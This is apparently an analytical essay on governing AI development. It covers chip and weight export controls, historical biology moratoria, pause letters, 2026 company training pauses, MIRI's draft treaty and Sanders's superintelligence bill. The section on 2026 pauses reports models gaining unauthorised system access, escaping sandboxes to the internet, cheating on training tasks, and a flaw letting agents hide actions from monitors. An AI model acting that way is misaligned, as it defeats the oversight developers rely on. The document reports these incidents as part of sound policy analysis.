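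Even so, it would not have restricted self-improvement. A company in California could have used its model's weights to build a successor without a licence, because nothing left the country. The entry also did not cover a model's architecture or the code around it, so it left out most knowledge of how to train a better model. The rule also relaxed the controls on deemed exports. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that permanent employees of companies based in the United States or its closest allies needed no licence to work with the weights, whatever their nationality.

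The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It removed the entry on model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unpublished AI software still falls under the general rules for embargoed countries and for restricted buyers and uses. But an American company can now send frontier weights to most of the world without a licence, even if its own staff consider the model too dangerous to release.

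### Chinese controls and an American scientific society

China also restricts exports of algorithms. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. One was personalised content recommendation based on data analysis, which describes TikTok's main algorithm, so Beijing could veto any sale that included the algorithm. The list has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of some of their best language models.

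Beijing has also tried to limit travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. Such advice covers knowledge that can't be described in a list of controlled items, such as an engineer's sense of which experiments are likely to fail. It also limits the contact through which Chinese and American researchers might come to agree about the dangers.

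Scientific bodies sometimes apply American rules more strictly than officials intended. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department put Huawei on its list of restricted companies, the IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. Chinese scientists protested, and some resigned from IEEE roles. The IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the department explained that the rules didn't require it.

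### Why chips are easier to control

A training method can fit into a short email. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, installed in servers, weigh around 160 tonnes. The chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. The chips also have to be replaced every few years, whereas a method only has to be stolen once.

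Chip controls also work without anyone judging an idea. A developer that learns a secret method still needs computing power to test it and train a large model with it. In the model of self-improvement described earlier, a shortage of chips for experiments could remove the acceleration altogether.

The controls have gaps. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve customers in China.

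The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) estimates that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

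The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies the government has already approved.

At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would need about 13 months to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which is far too slow for a frontier model. But the same chips could run the doctoral student's 480-chip-hour experiment about 37 times a day. The limit therefore affects large training runs much more than small experiments with new methods. It also counts separate sites together only if they are linked, so a company could apparently rent a little from each of several unconnected data centres.

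A legal challenge may overturn some or all of the rule. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that Congress never passed the bill.

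None of these controls limits what American companies do with their own chips. They help preserve a lead, but the companies and the government decide whether to use it for safety. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would tie export controls to safety by banning exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those Senator Sanders wants at home, including government approval of AI products before release. A country that wanted American chips would then have to restrain its own developers. But the required laws also cover electricity bills and union jobs, so the ban would probably apply to almost every American ally, including some that might have agreed to rules on safety alone.

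## Moratoria in biology and calls to pause AI

Senator Sanders's bill would also stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes the laws he wants. Biologists have more experience with such halts than other scientists, and four of their cases help to explain why researchers obey some and break others.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biochemists could join genes from different species and copy them in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to work with genes from a virus that causes tumours. A colleague warned him that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg put the work off because he couldn't be sure that he and his staff would be safe. Other researchers then began asking for the new tools. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some wanted to do the same experiment Berg had put off.

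In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Other work with animal DNA could continue, with care. The 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the first gene-cloning experiment, so some signatories had a lot to lose from the halt.

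They admitted that they were judging potential dangers from few data. They recommended that the NIH set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and that scientists hold an international meeting early the following year.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone complied with the request. It had no legal force, but the NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw its support. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules.

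The NIH issued those rules in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment with a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The rules also created universities' biosafety committees. The NIH could change the rules as evidence came in, and it relaxed them after experiments showed within a few years that the dangers were minimal.

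### Gain-of-function research

In the summer of 2014 an American government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Scientists had also been arguing about the bird flu papers for three years. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

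The pause halted 21 projects, and the NIH later made exceptions for ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new review procedure.

Officials had more trouble deciding what the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that used NIH money to support research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, whether its experiments fell under the pause. The NIH decided they didn't, because nobody had shown that the original viruses infected people. But it told the group to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

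President Trump's May 2025 order suspended funding again, this time for a wider range of experiments, and ended funding for such work in countries like China and Iran. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including tuberculosis studies that critics considered harmless. The replacement policy came out long after its deadline, and some researchers are still waiting for the new review to begin.

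### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. By 2015 the editing tool CRISPR had made this much easier, and several groups of scientists urged colleagues not to try it in people. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit, who had no power to enforce their position, declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They said laboratory work on embryos could continue.

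In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

A few months after the announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, proposed that governments commit to a moratorium of perhaps five years. No international agreement followed, but national laws impose some of the same limits. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, and a survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with one. In 2025, however, an American start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million from investors to study embryo editing.

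### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. The bacterium might therefore spread without limit and kill people, animals and plants.

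The signatories asked researchers not to build a mirror cell, and funders not to pay for one, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Chemists could continue to make mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. One signatory, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

Nobody has had much reason to break this halt yet, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away when the scientists wrote, and there was no product to sell.

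### What helped the halts hold

| | Few laboratories | Main funder | Clear line | Little immediate profit | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gain of function, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | No | No | Yes | Less so now | Vague |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but strict |

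Dependence on a main funder probably mattered most. A biologist who defied the NIH risked losing funding for all their work, including experiments the halt didn't cover. He Jiankui didn't depend on a funder that was enforcing the restraint. Fertility clinics already had much of the equipment he needed, and the children had been born before other scientists could condemn him.

The limit on heritable genome editing was about as clear as a limit can be, since an edited embryo is either transferred to a womb or not, but He Jiankui still violated it. A clear limit makes a halt easier to obey and violations easier to notice, but it can't replace enforcement.

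The condition for resuming gives researchers a reason to wait. After Berg's letter, they had to wait only seven months for a meeting that might let them continue, so they would have gained little by ignoring the moratorium. The 2025 suspension also had a deadline, but officials missed it, which may make researchers less willing to wait next time.

Four cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes, and mirror life has hardly faced a test.

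### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if companies couldn't arrange it quickly.

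Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first week, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the head of Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000.

The limit was hard to apply because nobody can measure how powerful a model is before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different test from power, since a small model can outperform a larger one, and outsiders couldn't have used it because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret.

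The safety standard was unclear too. In support of "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a footnote cites an international principle that AI systems should "not pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much lower standard. Another footnote lists technologies that society had paused before, including heritable editing and gain-of-function research. By 2023, He Jiankui had broken the restraint on heritable editing, and the American government had lifted its funding pause on gain-of-function research.

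No company paused in response. That April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) six months after its publication that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were locked in a "race to the bottom".

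### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published a shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it.

The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. More than 134,000 people have now signed.

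These are almost the same two conditions that the 2015 summit set for heritable editing, and they have the same weakness, because nobody has the job of deciding when scientists agree or the public approves. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, asked for a specific committee and meeting.

The 2025 threshold is also further away than the 2023 one. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies could keep selling and improving today's models, which makes the prohibition easier to accept. But they could also continue assisted self-improvement up to the threshold, and might cross it before anyone had tested the resulting system.

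Of the three proposals, the data-centre bill sets out most clearly how it would end. Sanders's moratorium would last until Congress had passed the required laws and one of them expressly lifted it. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Existing data centres could keep running, so a company could still use its current chips for work on self-improving AI. The moratorium would restrict this work more each year, because experiments need computing power and American companies could not build new sites in the United States to provide it.

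### The pauses of 2026

Three years after the letter, developers started to halt some of their own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the first pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could find and exploit serious security flaws by itself.

OpenAI immediately stopped all jobs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted them one by one. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Sales and other research continued.

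Before resuming, the company isolated its training environments more strictly and expanded its automated monitoring of the models' actions. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading company to disclose a pause. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute had reported a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and paused the higher-risk part of those models' reinforcement learning for several weeks. During the pause, it built a program to detect models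 trying to escape their training environments. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

Anthropic had already imposed a different kind of halt in April. It was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them, and models were learning to cheat on some of the tasks. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, found problems with more than 10 per cent of them, and put those back into use only after fixing them. This is a small example of a company making development wait for human review to catch up.

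OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models. OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed the paused work on 1 October.

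A leading company can therefore pause part of its training and resume it without losing its customers, which was far from obvious in 2023. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's summer slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risks.

These pauses are weak evidence that companies could manage a long or general one. They lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume. No outsider had to approve OpenAI's repairs. Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge called OpenAI's summer announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak. The testing organisations METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its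 production safeguards, but neither had verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart.

The conditions for restarting OpenAI's largest training run were probably too weak, because another model reached the internet less than a month after the restart. These three training pauses also came only after something had gone wrong, although Anthropic has since postponed training its next model without such an incident.

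### AI against the same conditions

AI meets the first condition fairly well. Perhaps a dozen companies can train a model near the frontier, because few others can afford the chips. But these companies are in at least two rival countries, whereas the biologists of 1974 mostly knew each other and could meet in one room.

AI companies have no common funder. They pay for research with revenue and investors' money, so no single body can cut off funding to a company that breaks a halt. The closest equivalent is the supply of chips, which a government could restrict to enforce a halt, but only against developers that still need to buy or rent more.

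A pause on AI research is also harder to define than the moratorium in biology. Berg's colleagues could tell before an experiment whether it would join a virus's DNA to a bacterium's. A limit on training compute can be equally clear in advance, but it doesn't cover progress from better methods. A limit on autonomous self-improvement would address the underlying concern more directly, but there is no agreement on where such self-improvement starts.

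The biggest difference between AI and biology is profit. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, just as the period of voluntary restraint was ending. AI companies already have huge sales and investors who expect more. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, have both said they would support slowing down if others did too, but so far companies have paused only individually.

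The last condition is the easiest to meet, because the organisers of a halt can write it themselves. They could name a test, a body to judge the results and a date for the first decision. A company's internal conditions for restarting don't serve the public in the same way, because the company both sets them and decides whether it has met them.

### Why biology may be a poor guide

The recombinant DNA halt is the most popular precedent, but its success may be weak evidence that an AI pause would work. It stopped two kinds of experiment at the edge of a large field, and researchers had plenty of other work to do. A pause on frontier training would stop the main project of several of the world's most valuable companies.

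The danger also turned out to be minimal, so nobody learned whether the rules would have contained a serious one. Biologists could study the hazard without first creating its most dangerous form, for example by measuring how long a weakened bacterium survived outside a laboratory. AI researchers may have to train a capable model before they can learn how it might escape.

Breaking a halt on large AI training runs would be harder to hide than He Jiankui's embryo editing was, so the comparison with biology is too pessimistic in this respect. A scientist can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory without anyone noticing, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity. This doesn't apply to small experiments with new training methods.

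### Whether a pause would backfire

Bostrom worries that AI could jump ahead after a pause. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs grows at least fourfold each year. If companies stopped large runs for two years but kept buying chips at that rate, they could then start a run 16 times as large as the last one. People would have had no chance to find new faults in models of intermediate size, where those faults might have done less harm.

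Companies that obeyed the pause would have lost ground to any that didn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which supports a halt, estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The world could then see a bigger jump in AI capabilities, made by a less careful developer.

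The stored-up computing power is a weaker objection than it first seems. Without a pause, companies would have reached the 16-fold run by the same date. With one, people lose the intermediate models, but the final model is no larger. A rule for resuming could bring the intermediate models back. If each run could be at most twice as large as the one before, with tests in between, a company would need four steps to reach 16 times. OpenAI did something similar on a small scale when it completed smaller training runs before restarting its largest. Sanders's bill would instead prevent companies from building up the computing power.

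A pause on self-improvement also interrupts the compounding. In the simple model with r = 2, suppose that developers keep doing research with their current AI but are not allowed to build a better one. After two years, their new ideas would let them build a system about 2.5 times as capable. Without the pause, each improved system would have sped up the research, and they would have reached about 5.8 times. The model leaves out the extra chips, so the real jump when the pause ends could be larger, but the pause still prevents more growth than it postpones.

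The objection about less careful developers is harder to answer. A leading developer can pause safely only for less time than its lead. The pauses of 2026 were all short enough, but a halt of several years would not be. Scher and colleagues accept this, so they propose a halt in every country, with limits on training compute and monitoring of chips.

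## Banning lines of AI research by law or treaty

In a November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty that would restrict AI research as well as training. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley whose leaders think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries would join. It would last until people knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

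### The limits on training and chips

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold. Some existing models already exceed the draft's limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for further training of a finished model, including any model that predates the agreement.

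A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would have to report it in advance and let officials see the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve it in writing. An international technical body could watch the run and order a pause if the model developed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. The technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Companies could keep running the models they already have.

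Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of their top speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore secretly complete a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete one that the agreement forbids outright.

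The doctoral student's self-rewriting agent needs eight chips for 60 hours, or roughly 7 × 10²⁰ operations. Neither limit would affect it, but Article VIII of the agreement, which covers research, might.

### Article VIII

The first clause restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power it needs
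- methods for spreading training over many places, which could let a developer stay below the chip limit in each of them
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide because it would use less electricity

A different version, *Article VIII*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It covers any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using AI, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. FlashAttention would clearly fall under this version, while under the other version officials would have to decide whether its efficiency gains were dramatic.

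The second clause of Scher and colleagues' version permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or finding new materials, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The website's version has no such exception. The exception would protect a lot of useful work, but it would be hard to tell in advance which research qualifies. The transformer paper, for example, would have looked like work on machine translation.

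The draft's third clause divides restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Governments would monitor controlled research and make it available to an international Research Controls division, and would have to prevent prohibited research entirely. The division would decide which work belongs in each category and could later propose moving the boundary. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move it immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need American and Chinese approval.

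This flexibility is useful because nobody can list the dangerous discoveries of the next decade. But it also means researchers couldn't tell from the agreement itself whether a project was illegal. They would have to ask, and the answer might change halfway through the project.

The fourth clause bars countries from assisting or sharing prohibited research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, and from supplying controlled tools or chips for it. Scher and colleagues want to stop people from splitting a project between countries, such as when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

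The ban on teaching and publishing goes further than any current AI law. In the United States, it would raise the constitutional question that the hydrogen bomb case left open. It might also stop researchers from warning each other about a dangerous method, unless they could use the secure reporting channels that another article of the draft requires.

Neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. Learning from human feedback is a method for training general-purpose AI, so the division would have had to decide whether to allow it. The student's project would have the same problem, because its purpose is to find better training code. An official could reasonably prohibit it even though the agreement's other limits don't restrict it.

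### Why a limit on computing power isn't enough

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it anyway because AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

They cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of k each year, the number of years it takes to fall a hundredfold is

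log 100 / log k

If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, and developers could then train it without telling anyone. Over the same period, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within the 10²⁴ limit.

Progress may be faster than this, and it can also jump. The transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, according to the same estimate, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The last column of this table adds one such jump at the start:

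| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ becomes 10²² | Years with a 7.2-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The 60-fold rate is the highest of the published estimates that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives. The estimates differ so much that nobody could predict whether a given threshold would work for one year or four.

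If officials responded by lowering the thresholds, at the threefold rate the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years, and after that to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers, and think it would be wrong to. Their best argument for restricting research is that the alternative is to monitor far more people.

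Their third reason, which is more speculative, is that another kind of AI might need much less computing power than today's AI. This is why the website's version restricts all research into other kinds of AI.

The calculation probably overstates how fast a limit on compute would fail by itself. Researchers measured the threefold rate while companies were spending more each year on chips and experiments. Under a cap of 10²⁴, nobody could test a new method at the scale of today's largest models, and investors would have less reason to pay for finding one. Progress might then be much slower, though nobody knows by how much, and a small team might still make an advance like the transformer. The case for some limit on research is therefore good if a halt is to last decades, but much weaker if it is to last a year or two.

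### Checking that nobody does the research

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the people who might have new research ideas, because a government can't count ideas as it can chips. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research and keep track of where they work. They could also place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. The plan has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists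 in peaceful jobs.

Anyone who reported a violation in good faith would be protected from dismissal or prosecution, and countries would offer them and their families asylum. Contracts that forbade such reports would be void. Officials with credible evidence of a secret project could demand entry to the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve the inspection, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

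The list of approved methods would restrict the use of discoveries. Inspectors would check the code for every run above 10²² FLOP against the list and reject any method not on it. A company that had secretly found a better method would have to disclose it before using it in a monitored data centre.

These measures would probably work against a large company, because a secret project with hundreds of staff would produce whistleblowers, unexplained gaps in people's careers and a big electricity bill.

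Three friends with a promising idea and 16 chips would be much harder to find. Officials wouldn't interview them unless one was already known in the field, and they might have no reason to report one another. Their experiments could stay below 10²² operations, so no inspector would see the code. Scher and colleagues concede that small efforts might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Such a group could do little damage as long as dangerous models need thousands of chips. But if it published a method that cut the number of chips needed a hundredfold, people anywhere could build dangerous models while staying under the thresholds.

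Most of the scheme would not work on AI systems that do research, because they cannot be usefully interviewed and have no work history to check. Running an existing model is also legal under the draft. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so they fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s. A small group could therefore use such a model as a research assistant without entering a monitored site.

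In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, METR's study of Anthropic makes that judgement harder to defend, at least for the best closed models, and open models have followed those within months. METR also thought that AI could not yet make the most important contributions by itself, so human researchers are still worth monitoring. But a treaty signed today would also need some way to monitor what running models do, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid because it is more invasive than monitoring training.

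### Whether a ban would give states too much power

Kurzweil objected to Joy that broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian state, and the same objection applies to this plan. A government with the power to question researchers, follow their careers and ban some teaching could use that power against its critics. It could also favour one company by classifying a rival's work as prohibited.

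*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology and that one more ban would change little. Treaties on nuclear weapons did not lead to totalitarianism. It also argues that a ban would not be very invasive if it came soon, because a frontier model still needs a huge number of specialised chips. The proposed treaty would also stop governments themselves from building superintelligence.

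Scher and colleagues accept that states could misuse parts of the agreement, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest keeping officials' authority narrow, making their work transparent and sharing control between countries.

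The comparison with nuclear treaties works well for the limits on chips, because inspecting a few hundred large data centres, like inspecting nuclear plants, would hardly affect most people's lives. It works less well for Article VIII's restrictions on research, since universities everywhere teach machine learning and millions of people use it at work. The American government does restrict what private citizens may say about nuclear bomb design, but this affects few people because few want to discuss it.

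The argument that the present course is worse than a ban depends on how likely superintelligence is and whether the ban would prevent it. For someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, a ban would mean accepting surveillance now to avoid an unlikely concentration of power later.

Military sites are another weakness. The draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, because intelligence agencies and armed forces would otherwise refuse to take part. But a government would be most likely to break the agreement at those facilities. A version that bound universities more strictly than armies would increase state power in the way critics fear.

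### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also helped write the draft agreement, asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The table gives some of them:

| Difficulty of reversing | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued progress in training methods; a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power; the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
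| Difficult | Chips spread among too many owners to track; effective training across many small sites; heavy dependence on AI in daily life |
| Reversible | Lobbying by AI companies; states refusing inspections; leaders unwilling to enforce the rules |

A dangerous model is hard to eliminate once it has been trained, even if the developer never releases it. Training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, so a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can also run on a few. Officials could restrict its training by monitoring large data centres, but they would have to monitor small clusters too if they wanted to restrict its use.

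Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. This definition makes sense for self-improvement, but it sets a low threshold. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, some companies' internal models may already be close to meeting it, and the easiest time to impose a halt may have passed.

One argument for governments to act early is that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance. This is a good argument for precautions with small downsides, but it is less helpful for those with large ones, because a warning that the point might be anywhere applies equally well every year.

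Most of his recommendations are fairly cheap. Governments would find out where existing chips are and require new ones to report their location. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and try to keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. Companies would have to report their models' abilities, especially their ability to automate AI research. None of these measures would stop research, but a government would need many of them to enforce a ban, a pause or a slower pace of development.

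### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced the American bill that comes closest to MIRI's plan. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Besides the ban and the pause, it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of the new department could adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system.

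The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous abilities. It would supervise the removal of abilities such as evading shutdown and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Sanders and Casar propose a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

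The ban on fine-tuning could backfire. Developers often fix a fault in a released model by training it further, for example to refuse a new kind of dangerous request. Read literally, the pause would forbid this for any model above the threshold, and the public would keep using the faulty version. An exception for safety fixes would solve the problem, but companies could try to use it for other improvements.

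The end of the pause also depends on factors unrelated to AI. If Congress refused to fund the department, it would stay understaffed and the pause would continue indefinitely.

Unlike MIRI's draft, the bill mainly limits large systems rather than research methods. A university could keep looking for better ways to train small models. The yearly adjustment could offset steady progress in such methods but would respond slowly to a jump like the transformer.

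*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, justifies the bill partly by citing AI companies' own promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and the announcement claims that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That is unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed training pauses in August, though no outsider could have enforced either pause.

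### Whether the definition covers existing systems

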